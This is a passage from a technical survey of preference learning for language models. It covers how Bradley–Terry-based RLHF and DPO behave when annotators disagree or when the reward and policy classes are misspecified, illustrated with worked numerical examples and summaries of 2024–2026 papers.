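A distortion ratio also depends on where utility is set to zero, which can't be determined from comparisons. A method loses three times as much average utility in the 80/20 example as in the lower-bound example (0.12 versus 0.04), even though its distortion ratio is much smaller (1.25 versus 5).

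Averaging may cause fewer errors in real populations than in either example. Aouad and colleagues prove that if users' deviations from the average utilities are symmetrically distributed, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair. The 80/20 population violates this condition because most users lean slightly one way and a few lean strongly the other. Under symmetry, the standard fit can still be biased, but the sign estimator, which is trained for agreement with the labels, recovers the right order. Aouad and colleagues also tested the sign estimator on simulated users calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry. The standard fit disagreed with the order of average utility on 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8%. A 12% error rate is far from the worst cases, but simulated users are only indirect evidence about real ones.

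### One ranking for different users

Some harms of pooling do not depend on comparing utilities. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) studies LMArena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all users' votes. Suppose 60% of users rank six language models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The fit puts a, b and c on top, although they are the last three choices of 40% of users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* constructs a second population that splits 60–40 in the same direction on every pair, but in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c. The same top three serves the second population well and the first badly, but the two populations can't be distinguished from their pooled votes.

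They call a top-k list locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds one-third, so the list is unstable. (The term is about representation, not about whether scores fluctuate as votes arrive.)

To test this on realistic preferences, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from a public LMArena dataset. They computed a Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 leading models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated each user's ranking by randomly varying one category's ranking. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the pooled ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation only the top five was unstable, and with high variation the pooled ranking was stable because no large group agreed on an excluded model. The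 paper's own ranking methods were stable in every case, but they choose each user's pairs adaptively, so they can't run on votes that a platform has already collected. The simulation also gives each user a fixed ranking based on one prompt category, whereas a real user may want different models for different tasks.

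## Guarantees that model annotators separately

Pooling annotators' labels discards the record of which ones came from the same person. A method that keeps or reconstructs this record can optimize for each annotator, for the average across annotators, or for the worst-off group. Its guarantees depend largely on how much information is available about who gave which label.

### What anonymous comparisons hide

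Suppose annotators belong to a few hidden types, each with its own scores, and each annotator anonymously compares one pair. In the three hypothetical populations below, everyone follows Bradley–Terry when comparing pairs and Plackett–Luce when choosing among three. Scores are listed in the order A, B, C.

| Half the annotators | The other half | Every pair | Choice of the best of three (A, B, C) |
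|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 50–50 | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| 2, 4, 0 | 2, 0, 4 | 50–50 | 12%, 44%, 44% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 50–50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

B is a natural compromise in the first population because everyone ranks it in the middle. In the second population the compromise is A, and in the third everyone is indifferent. Pairwise labels cannot distinguish these three populations, however many are collected.

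If two people have exactly opposite scores, their probabilities of choosing A over B add up to 1, however strong their preferences are, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. Together they contribute an even split to every pair, so replacing them with any other two people with opposite scores, or with two indifferent people, wouldn't change the data. More prompts and responses don't help distinguish these cases if the two people's scores are opposite on those as well.

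*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that binary comparisons cannot identify a mixture of annotator types, while rankings of three or more responses can. For the populations in the table, even annotators' top choices are enough to tell them apart. Both halves of the first population rarely pick B as the best of three, so B is rarely chosen overall, whereas the differences between the halves cancel out in binary comparisons. A full ranking also records that the same person prefers A to B and B to C, which separate anonymous comparisons cannot show.

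This identification still relies on a model of each person. With one ranking per person, we can't tell whether half the population holds each order or everyone switches between the two at random. Plackett–Luce rules out the second explanation, because a person who splits evenly on every pair must score all three options equally and would pick B a third of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity in pairwise data, where a split vote can come from lasting differences between people, from ties hidden by a forced choice, or from both.

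### Inferring the types

Expectation-maximization (EM) can turn such data into a separate policy for each hidden type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the EM variants of DPO, including the one by Chidambaram and colleagues, as inferring types and training type-specific policies together. Each policy implies a reward, which gives a probability L_k(i) for person i's labels if that person belongs to type k. With w_k as the estimated share of type k, the probability that person i belongs to it is

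$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{w_k\,L_k(i)}{\sum_l w_l\,L_l(i)} .$$

The algorithm then refits each policy by DPO, weighting each person's labels by γ_ik, updates the shares, and repeats. Suppose two types are equally common, and a label has a probability of 80% under the first type's policy and 30% under the second's. Given that label, the probability that its annotator belongs to the first type is 73%. With three such labels from the same person, it rises to 95%, so knowing which labels came from the same person helps even when the learner doesn't know the types.

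EM can converge to a local optimum, and it requires choosing the number of types. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that EM is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues aim for a single policy that maximizes the average reward across types, minus the usual KL penalty. They extend the one-comparison limit from the previous section to every continuous link function, so anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the ranking by average reward. But a little extra information makes it possible to improve on DPO.

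Survey data give some reason to model annotators separately. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer option appeared as the alternative in a comparison. This could change the pooled Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. The ranking by average reward does not depend on how often each option appears.

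Standard DPO treats the population's win rate as if it were the win rate at the average score gap. A Taylor expansion adds a correction for disagreement:

$$P(A\succ B)\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V .$$

Here Δ̄ is the average gap between A's and B's scores, V is the variance of the gap across annotators, and α is 1 in theory and 0 in standard DPO. V can be estimated from pairs of labels by the same person, but not from anonymous data. A person who chooses A with probability p chooses it twice in a row with probability p². Averaging p² over people and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p, and dividing that by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an estimate of V.

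The method trains a network to predict the joint outcome of two different comparisons by one annotator, then gives it the same pair for both comparisons. Annotators therefore don't have to answer the same question twice, but the estimate depends on how well the network generalizes to repeated pairs.

In a synthetic test, Shirali and colleagues placed 40 responses on a circle and simulated three equally common annotator types whose favorite responses were 10 steps apart. The average reward was highest near the two outer favorites, but DPO favored responses near the middle one. The corrected version of DPO favored the outer two at α = 1, and did so more strongly at larger values of α.

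The expansion is reliable only when disagreement is moderate. In the earlier 80/20 example, annotators choose A 58% of the time although B leads by 1.2 points on average. With α = 1 and the exact variance of p, the corrected formula gives that same 58% at three different gaps, with A ahead by 0.55, A ahead by 1.9, or B ahead by 2.5. A learner could settle on any of these, and the first two wrongly put A ahead of B.

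### Repeating the question

Asking each person the same question d times removes the need for a Taylor expansion. In Aiyer and Shao's October 2026 result from the previous section, the necessary and sufficient d grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in average utility.

The lower bound follows from the limited information in d answers per user. If a user chooses A with probability p, a particular sequence of d answers with w choices of A has probability p^w(1 − p)^{d−w}, a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Even with unlimited users, the data therefore determine only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share all these averages but rank A and B in opposite orders.

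The difference in average utility that such populations can hide is at least of order tanh(η/4)^d/d, where η is the sharpness of users' choices. The factor tanh(η/4)^d shrinks by more than half with each extra answer if η is 2, but by just over 1% if η is 10. The logarithmic rate is therefore much less reassuring when people choose very consistently.

One method that achieves the rate replaces each user's estimated log-odds with a difference of harmonic numbers. If a user chooses A in w of d answers, the estimated utility gap is

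$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\big(H_w-H_{d-w}\big),\qquad H_w=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1w,\quad H_0=0 .$$

A user who picks A three times out of three gets a gap of 1.83/η, where the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. The version mentioned earlier stops at a random point and gives later answers more weight to compensate. For example, if half the users continue after each answer, the term that needs two answers counts double and the term that needs three counts four times. For a fixed sharpness, this method needs only a constant number of answers per user and task on average, although the maximum still grows with log(1/ε). Both methods need a number of user-task combinations that grows with 1/ε², and both require the sharpness to be known in advance.

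Ordinary voting data, such as the Chatbot Arena votes in the previous section, fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on more realistic preferences by splitting a later Arena dataset into 30 groups of prompts, fitting scores for five language models in each group, and simulating repeated answers. When they changed the mix of tasks without changing average utilities, simply averaging users' estimated gaps took many more repetitions, while their other methods were barely affected.

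### A reward for each person

If the learner knows which labels each person gave, it can estimate a separate reward for each person. A few dozen labels per person are too few to estimate thousands of weights well, so *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that is mostly shared. A common function ψ compresses the language model's d features into k, and person i's reward is r_i = θ_i·ψ, where only the k weights θ_i are specific to that person. Maximum likelihood fits ψ and all the weights jointly, and each person then gets a cautious policy like Zhu and colleagues'.

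For N people with n comparisons each, the loss for person i relative to a target policy is, apart from a regularization term, at most

$$C_i\,\sqrt{\,c_1\,\frac{k\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N\,n}\;+\;c_2\,\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{n}\,}\;.$$

C_i measures coverage for person i, and 𝒩 is again the bracketing number, here for all the rewards together. The first term is the error from learning the shared function, which is learned from everyone's labels. The second is the error from learning one person's weights, which only that person's labels can reduce. The factors c₁ and c₂ still grow exponentially with the reward range.

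If ψ is linear, log 𝒩 grows as dk + Nk, up to log factors, compared with Nd if each person has d separate weights. With 4,096 features, k = 10 and 1,000 people, that is about 51,000 instead of 4.1 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms inside the square root sum to about 520/n, compared with 4,096/n when each person's reward is fitted separately. With fewer than about 100 people, the shared bound would be worse than the separate one. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(k/n), so some error per person is unavoidable.

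The theorem assumes that the class contains the true shared function and everyone's true weights. It also requires diversity, meaning that people's weight vectors spread over all k directions. Formally, if Θ is the matrix with columns θ₁, …, θ_N, the square of its k-th largest singular value must grow at least in proportion to N/k. Disagreement makes a pooled fit wrong, but it is needed here because if everyone had the same weights, their labels would reveal only one combination of the k shared features, and a newcomer with different tastes might depend on another.

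Modeling a new person requires fitting only k weights, because ψ can be reused. In the linear example, that means fitting 10 numbers instead of 4,096, but errors in ψ carry over to the new person's model.

Training a language model for each person may still be impractical, so Park and colleagues also divide people into K clusters and assign each person to the cluster whose reward best predicts their labels. More clusters leave fewer labels for each, while fewer clusters group people with different preferences. In the bound, this mismatch is the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the average log-likelihood of a person's labels and that of their cluster's labels. Collecting more labels per person doesn't remove it. Even with no mismatch, the bound on the loss shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for individual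 rewards.

### One policy for several parties

Many developers want a single model and must decide how to combine different people's rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, separate this choice from estimating the rewards. They consider M known parties, each a person or a group, whose labels follow Bradley–Terry with a linear reward. As in Park and colleagues, the parties' rewards share a small number r of directions.

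If V_m(π) is the average reward that party m gets from policy π, the three main options are:

- utilitarian welfare, the average of the V_m;
- Nash welfare, their geometric mean (unrelated to the Nash policy);
- egalitarian welfare, the smallest V_m.

In the first population in the table at the start of this section, all three responses average a score of 2, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally. The other two rules choose B because it gives both halves of the population a score of 2, while A and C each give one half 4 and the other 0.

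The learner builds a confidence set for each party's reward and picks the policy with the best worst-case welfare. Under any of the three rules, its welfare falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\Big)} .$$

The rule determines which policy counts as best, so it can change the coverage factor C\*, but the rest of the bound stays the same. The worst-off party's reward is therefore no harder to guarantee than the average, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses equally well.

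Comparisons don't support the three rules equally well. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards plus a constant gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the preferences. Nash and egalitarian welfare depend on where each party's scale starts, which comparisons can't determine. For example, suppose A is worth 1 to one party and 0 to another, B is worth 0.45 to both, and we add a constant to keep all values positive. With a constant of 1.5, Nash welfare ranks B higher (the products are 3.80 for B and 3.75 for A). With a constant of 3, it ranks A higher (12.0 for A and 11.9 for B). Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and state their guarantees for a fixed constant.

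The simulation had 24 parties in three groups with different preferences, and the minimum number of comparisons per party ranged from 150 to 3,000. The joint method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling all labels. Pooling did badly even when every party had equal total weight, so unequal numbers of labels were not the main problem. But the simulated parties followed the assumed model exactly, and the test did not involve a language model.

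A second theorem by Zhong and colleagues drops Bradley–Terry even within a party. The learner estimates a table of win rates for each party, averages the tables, and finds a cautious version of the Nash policy. Let a be the number of responses per prompt and S the number of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rival's wins exceed its losses by more than a fraction

$$8\,a\,\log\!\Big(\frac{4MSa^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}$$

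of comparisons, where C\* is now a coverage ratio for pairs of responses. For one prompt, ten responses and ten parties, guaranteeing a win rate of at least 45% with 95% probability would take more than 80 million labels per party. Averaging win rates also loses the strength of preferences, as pooling does, so if the parties were split as in the 80/20 example, the method would still favor A.

### A label from every type

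The richest data in these papers contain a label from every annotator type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with such data, a modified DPO can find the best policy for the average reward, but only by ignoring every pair on which the types disagree.

Let Δ_u be type u's score gap between A and B, and let U be the number of types, all equally common. Under Bradley–Terry, each type's odds of choosing A are exp(Δ_u), so

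$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose }A)}{P(\text{all types choose }B)}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{U\bar\Delta} .$$

Among unanimous pairs, the labels therefore follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with a gap equal to U times the average gap. Given unlimited data, training only on these pairs and multiplying the gap in the DPO loss by U recovers the best policy. Suppose two types prefer A by 1 point and a third prefers B by 3. A wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons, although B has the higher average. The three types agree only 9.4% of the time, but when they do, they choose B in 73% of cases, which gives the correct average gap of one-third of a point.

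For more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that every consistent loss must discard disagreements, if it depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign. A short argument shows why for smooth losses. Let G be the set of types that choose A, and let g(G) be the slope of the loss for that pattern of votes at the correct policy. The expected slope there must be zero. Dropping a factor common to all patterns, this means

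$$\sum_{G} g(G)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{u\in G}\Delta_u\Big)=0 .$$

The correct policy depends only on the average gap, so this equation must hold for every combination of individual gaps with that average. If G contains all types or none, the exponential depends only on the average. For any other G, it changes with the individual gaps, and these exponentials can't cancel for every combination. The slope for each such G must therefore be zero, so those votes provide no training signal.

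Keeping only the pairs on which all types agree discards most of the data when there are many types. If every type is indifferent between A and B, four types all agree on one pair in eight on average, and ten types on one in 512.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pair loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts. They simulated three types of annotator, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO's implied reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when trained on anonymous labels and on 71.7% with the unanimous-pair loss. For separately trained reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But to build the training set, they redrew each pair's labels until all three types agreed. The gains therefore don't account for the discarded labels, which would make such data expensive to collect from real annotators.

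To get around the theorem, they fit a reward for each annotator type, average the rewards, relabel the data with the average, and then run DPO. This uses every label and is consistent if the learner can identify each type's reward, but developers must train and store a model for each type.

### Requirements and targets

Most of these methods assume that Bradley–Terry holds for each person or type of annotator, rather than for the whole population. An individual's answers can still violate that assumption. If one person's answers change with the order of the responses, for example, a learner may mistake that for a difference in taste. The table compares the labels each method needs, its goal, and its remaining assumptions.

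| Method | Data needed | Target | Main assumption retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM with DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Rankings of three or more, no identities | Each hidden type | Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce within each type |
| Corrected DPO (Shirali and colleagues) | Two labels from the same person | Average, approximately | Known link within each type, moderate disagreement |
| Repeated answers (Aiyer and Shao) | Several answers per user, task and pair | Average | Bradley–Terry within each user and task, known sharpness |
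| Shared features (Park and colleagues) | Labels grouped by person | Each user | Known link within each person, realizable rewards, diversity |
| Clustering (Park and colleagues) | Labels grouped by person | Each cluster | As above, with similar people in each cluster |
| Welfare rules (Zhong and colleagues) | Labels grouped by party | Average, geometric mean or worst-off party | Bradley–Terry within each party, realizable linear rewards |
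| Averaged win rates (Zhong and colleagues) | Labels grouped by party, few responses | A policy that no rival beats on average | Fixed win rates within each party, no scores |
| Unanimous pairs (Shirali and colleagues) | A label from every type on every pair | Average | Bradley–Terry within each type |

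## The case that the reward class is the weaker assumption

Fitting a separate reward for each annotator does not help if the learner cannot represent those rewards. Some researchers consider this a more serious gap in the theory than the Bradley–Terry assumption. They argue that even if people follow Bradley–Terry exactly, training can go wrong when the true reward lies outside the reward class or the best policy lies outside the policy class.

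### What realizability means for a neural network

Realizability is a real restriction even though a sufficiently large neural network can approximate almost any continuous function, because the proofs need a fixed class of limited complexity. In Zhan and colleagues' theorem, for example, the required number of labels grows with log 𝒩, so a class that contained every possible reward would give no guarantee. Training also reaches only some of the functions that a network can represent, because it starts from one set of weights and stops after a limited number of steps.

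Preference data are too sparse to estimate rewards without restricting the reward class. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which had scored 130 language models from 1.7 million votes, or more than 26,000 matches per model. A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, so it has N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model must therefore predict scores from features that responses share.

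Sun and colleagues prove how fast a deep network can learn to do this. Their theorem assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry and that a known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1. It also makes four further assumptions:

- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. A parameter ν measures its smoothness (Hölder smoothness), and larger values mean a smoother function.
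- Few comparisons are lopsided. The share of pairs in which one response wins with probability t or less is at most a constant times t^α, for some α between 0 and 1.
- The network has L layers of ReLU units and weights no larger than 1, and its number of nonzero weights grows with the number of labels n at a set rate.
- Training brings the loss close to the lowest value the network could reach, and the permitted gap shrinks as n grows.

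The fitted probabilities p̂ then approach the true ones p at the rate

$$R_B(p,\hat p)\;\le\;c\,B\,L\,\varphi_n\log^2 n,\qquad \varphi_n\;\propto\; n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\nu}{(1+\alpha)\nu+d}} .$$

R_B is the average KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, with each log-ratio capped at B.

The rate depends heavily on the embedding dimension d. If α = 1 and ν = 2, the exponent is −4/(4 + d). Halving φ_n then takes about 11 times as many labels with ten features, and more than 10³⁰⁸ times as many with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. Real rewards may depend on far fewer directions, but the theorem does not use this. It therefore shows that the method eventually works, but not why it works on realistic amounts of data.

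In the theorem, the network grows with the data, so no single network has to contain the true reward. But the embedding must contain all the information the reward depends on. If a response with a real citation and one with an invented citation have the same embedding, no network built on that embedding can score them differently.

### One pair per prompt fits any preferences

Suppose a dataset has many prompts, each with two responses, A and B, that appear nowhere else. For each prompt, let p be the true probability that annotators choose A, and assume p is never 0 or 1. If B scores 0 and A scores log(p/(1 − p)), Bradley–Terry reproduces every probability exactly. So if the reward can be any function, no number of labels on these pairs can refute Bradley–Terry. Thurstone's link would fit equally well with different scores.

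A third response to the same prompt makes the model testable, because the product rule then predicts the third preference from the other two. The test requires annotators to compare all three pairs, and the labels must come from more than one ranking. A dataset with a single ranking of several responses per prompt cannot show a cycle, because every ranking is transitive.

The other testable predictions come from generalizing across prompts. Suppose the reward is linear, and three prompts each have one pair of responses, A and B. Their feature vectors differ by z₁ in the first pair, z₂ in the second, and z₁ + z₂ in the third. If annotators choose A 73% of the time in each of the first two pairs, Bradley–Terry with a linear reward predicts 88% for the third. If the observed figure is 60%, at least one of the two assumptions is wrong, but the data can't show which. Adding one feature that separates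 the third pair from the others would remove the conflict. Data of this kind therefore test the preference model and the reward class only together.

### DPO can only fit rewards that its policy can express

DPO has no separate reward class. A policy π_θ with parameters θ implies the reward

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

so the reward class consists of whatever rewards the policy's parameters can produce. The usual derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A language model has many parameters, but far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, by the same pair-weighted KL divergence that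 any misspecified Bradley–Terry fit minimizes.

Their example has three responses and a policy with one parameter. The true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the starting model produces all three equally often. The policy's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising A's probability relative to C's lowers B's relative to C's by the same factor. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are s for A, −s for B and 0 for C, where s = βθ. No value of s matches the true gaps between rewards, so the result depends on which pairs annotators compare.

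| Pairs compared | Fitted s | Order of fitted scores | Average true reward with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A with C | 1 | A, C, B | 0.85 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | B, C, A | 1.17 |
| Only A with B | −0.50 | B, C, A | 1.20 |

The starting model's average reward is 1, so training on comparisons of A with C makes the model worse, and the best response becomes the least likely. Neither more labels nor a better optimizer can fix this. The starting model produces every response a third of the time, so coverage isn't the problem. Two-stage RLHF with the exact reward and a strong KL penalty gives the same policy as s = −0.50 whatever pairs annotators compare, because it maximizes average reward under that penalty rather than matching preference probabilities.

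The reversal occurs only if annotators compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. If responses were drawn independently from the starting model, each pair would be compared equally often and the right response would rank first. The example shows that misspecification can cause a reversal, but not how often this happens in language models. A model with billions of parameters can usually fit the tens of thousands of pairs in its training set, so any harm is more likely to appear in responses outside that set.

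### Adding the missing directions

Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, gives each response an extra score δ during training and discards it afterwards. The loss for a pair in which annotators chose y⁺ over y⁻ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)+\delta(x,y^+)-\delta(x,y^-)\big),$$

subject to

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0 .$$

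The constraint limits δ to reward changes that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged when the KL penalty is strong. In the example, δ must be the same for A and B. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ absorbs. The combined scores fit every pair exactly, so the frequencies no longer matter, and the policy gets s = −0.50. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this works in general for large β with unlimited data.

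In practice, AuxDPO learns two extra scores for each labeled pair and replaces the constraint with a penalty. This version is further from the theorem than it looks. The constraint has one equation for each model parameter, and the AuxDPO paper notes that parameters usually far outnumber labeled pairs. If the gradients for the sampled responses are linearly independent, the constraint forces all the extra scores to zero (δ = 0), which gives ordinary DPO. Any benefit then depends on the penalty being weak enough to allow a nonzero δ.

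AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct answer as the preferred response, gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Across three models, AuxDPO beat DPO in every test of whether the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. These main comparisons did not include two-stage RLHF. They also can't show that AuxDPO helped by correcting misspecification, since its extra scores for individual responses might also compensate for mislabeled pairs.

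### RLHF or DPO, depending on the class

The true reward may lie in the reward class while the best policy lies outside the policy class, or the reverse. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two-stage RLHF with DPO in each case, assuming Bradley–Terry labels, unlimited data and perfect optimization. It measures quality by true reward minus the KL penalty.

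| True reward in the reward class? | Best policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Either can do better |

When only the policy class is too small, RLHF does better than DPO because it learns the exact reward and then searches the available policies for the one that maximizes it. DPO instead looks for the policy whose implied reward best matches the labels, as in the three-response example. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, can still do worse than RLHF.

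If both classes are too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. Online DPO can then outperform both, because its comparisons concentrate on responses that the policy produces. If one class is strictly larger than the other, either method can still produce the better policy, because a larger class guarantees only a better fit to the preference probabilities.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods differ for another reason: the starting model may strongly favor the worse response. Suppose response A's true score is 1 point higher than B's, but the starting model produces B 20 times as often as A. The optimal RLHF policy at β = 1 still produces B 7.4 times as often. But with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and an unrestricted policy class, that policy also minimizes the DPO loss. The starting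 model can therefore lead both methods to favor the worse response, but whether they share a solution depends on the restrictions on the classes.

### Why the policy may be harder to represent

Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to be the usual bottleneck in a comparison of equally large models. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time. At each token, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability by exp(q/β) and rescales. The value q depends on how the starting model would continue:

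$$q=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{\text{continuation}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose β = 1 and a token can lead to a good response with a reward of 4 or a bad one with a reward of 0. If the starting model continues to the good response 10% of the time, q is 1.85. If it does so 1% of the time, q is 0.43, even though the finished responses have the same rewards. The policy must therefore capture both the reward and the starting model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often use a small reward model. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

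The same difference can affect how many labels a learner needs. In a two-token task where the reward depends on only k of d features, the best policy may depend on all d. Shi and colleagues prove that with n labels, a reward learner restricted to k nonzero weights has a squared error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n once n reaches roughly d². If 5% of 4,096 features matter, DPO's rate is about 2.4 times the reward learner's, ignoring constants. But finding the best k features is computationally hard. The paper's efficient alternative has an error bound of order √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower bound on DPO applies.

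Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters, and another GPT-2 model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. RLHF also did worse when they applied both restrictions, which they attribute to the weaker reward model. The results agree with the theory for small models and simulated labels. Developers of real systems don't know the true reward, so they can't tell which row of the table applies to them.

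### When disagreement meets a restricted class

A reward class can contain every annotator's reward and still be too small to represent their pooled preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies this in a model where each annotator has a linear reward and the learned reward must also be linear. It considers two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if every annotator ranks A above B, the learned reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency, as before, requires the learned ranking to match the majority's, but here only when some linear reward can produce that ranking.

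Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward violates both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the result for a broad family of losses, including every strictly convex loss that can fall below its value at a score gap of 0, so replacing the logistic loss with another standard loss does not prevent the violations.

A linear fit can rank responses in an order that every annotator rejects. Suppose accuracy and formality are the only features, and every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 1. Formality has a weight of 2 for 40% of annotators and −2 for the other 60%, and everyone always chooses the response with the higher score. In each pair, one response is 1 point more accurate. The same response is also more formal, by 1 point in half the pairs and by 3 points in the rest. The 60% always reject this response, so it wins 40% of comparisons in both kinds of pair. The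 linear fit reproduces these rates exactly with a weight of −0.41 on accuracy and 0 on formality. When two responses are equally formal, it therefore ranks the less accurate one higher, although every annotator prefers the more accurate one.

Adding unanimous labels may not correct this. If annotators also compare two responses that differ only by 0.01 in accuracy, equally often, and all choose the more accurate one, the fitted weight on accuracy is still −0.35 because such a small difference has almost no influence on the fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proof that also uses two nearly identical responses that everyone ranks the same way.

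An unrestricted reward avoids the Pareto violation if annotators have complete rankings and compare all pairs equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. It can still violate majority consistency, as the five-annotator example showed. There are also remedies within the linear class. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) satisfies both requirements by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates them less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit, and leaves nonlinear rewards as an open question.

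### Richer features can expose cycles

Enlarging the reward class doesn't always solve the problem, because finer features can reveal preferences that no reward can fit. Dong and colleagues make this exact for a reward that depends on an embedding. Let p be the pooled preference for a pair, and let p̃ be the average preference over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from it. The expected loss of a reward r exceeds the lowest possible loss by

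$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where Δr is the score gap. The embedding loss measures the distinctions that the embedding misses. The agreement cost measures how far a reward is from matching the preferences that remain visible.

Their example is the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities. An embedding that cannot distinguish A from C averages each preference with its opposite, so every pair looks like a 50–50 split. A constant reward fits that perfectly, and the whole excess is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but it preserves the cycle, so the best reward is still constant and the whole excess is agreement cost. In both cases, the excess is 0.057 per comparison of two different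 responses.

Dong and colleagues prove that as the embedding becomes finer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They found the same pattern in synthetic data and in people's preferences among jokes and kinds of sushi, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. The larger reward class can't produce that minimum alone. With unlimited data and exact fitting, a finer embedding never raises the loss of the best unrestricted reward, because the reward can ignore the extra detail. The minimum requires limited data, imperfect training or a limit on the size of score gaps, such as the one in their theorem.

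### What held-out data can show

Developers usually check a reward model on labels held out of training. The average log-loss on those labels combines random variation in people's choices with both kinds of misfit, so it can't reveal a poor fit by itself, as the earlier 90%, 60% and 60% cycle showed.

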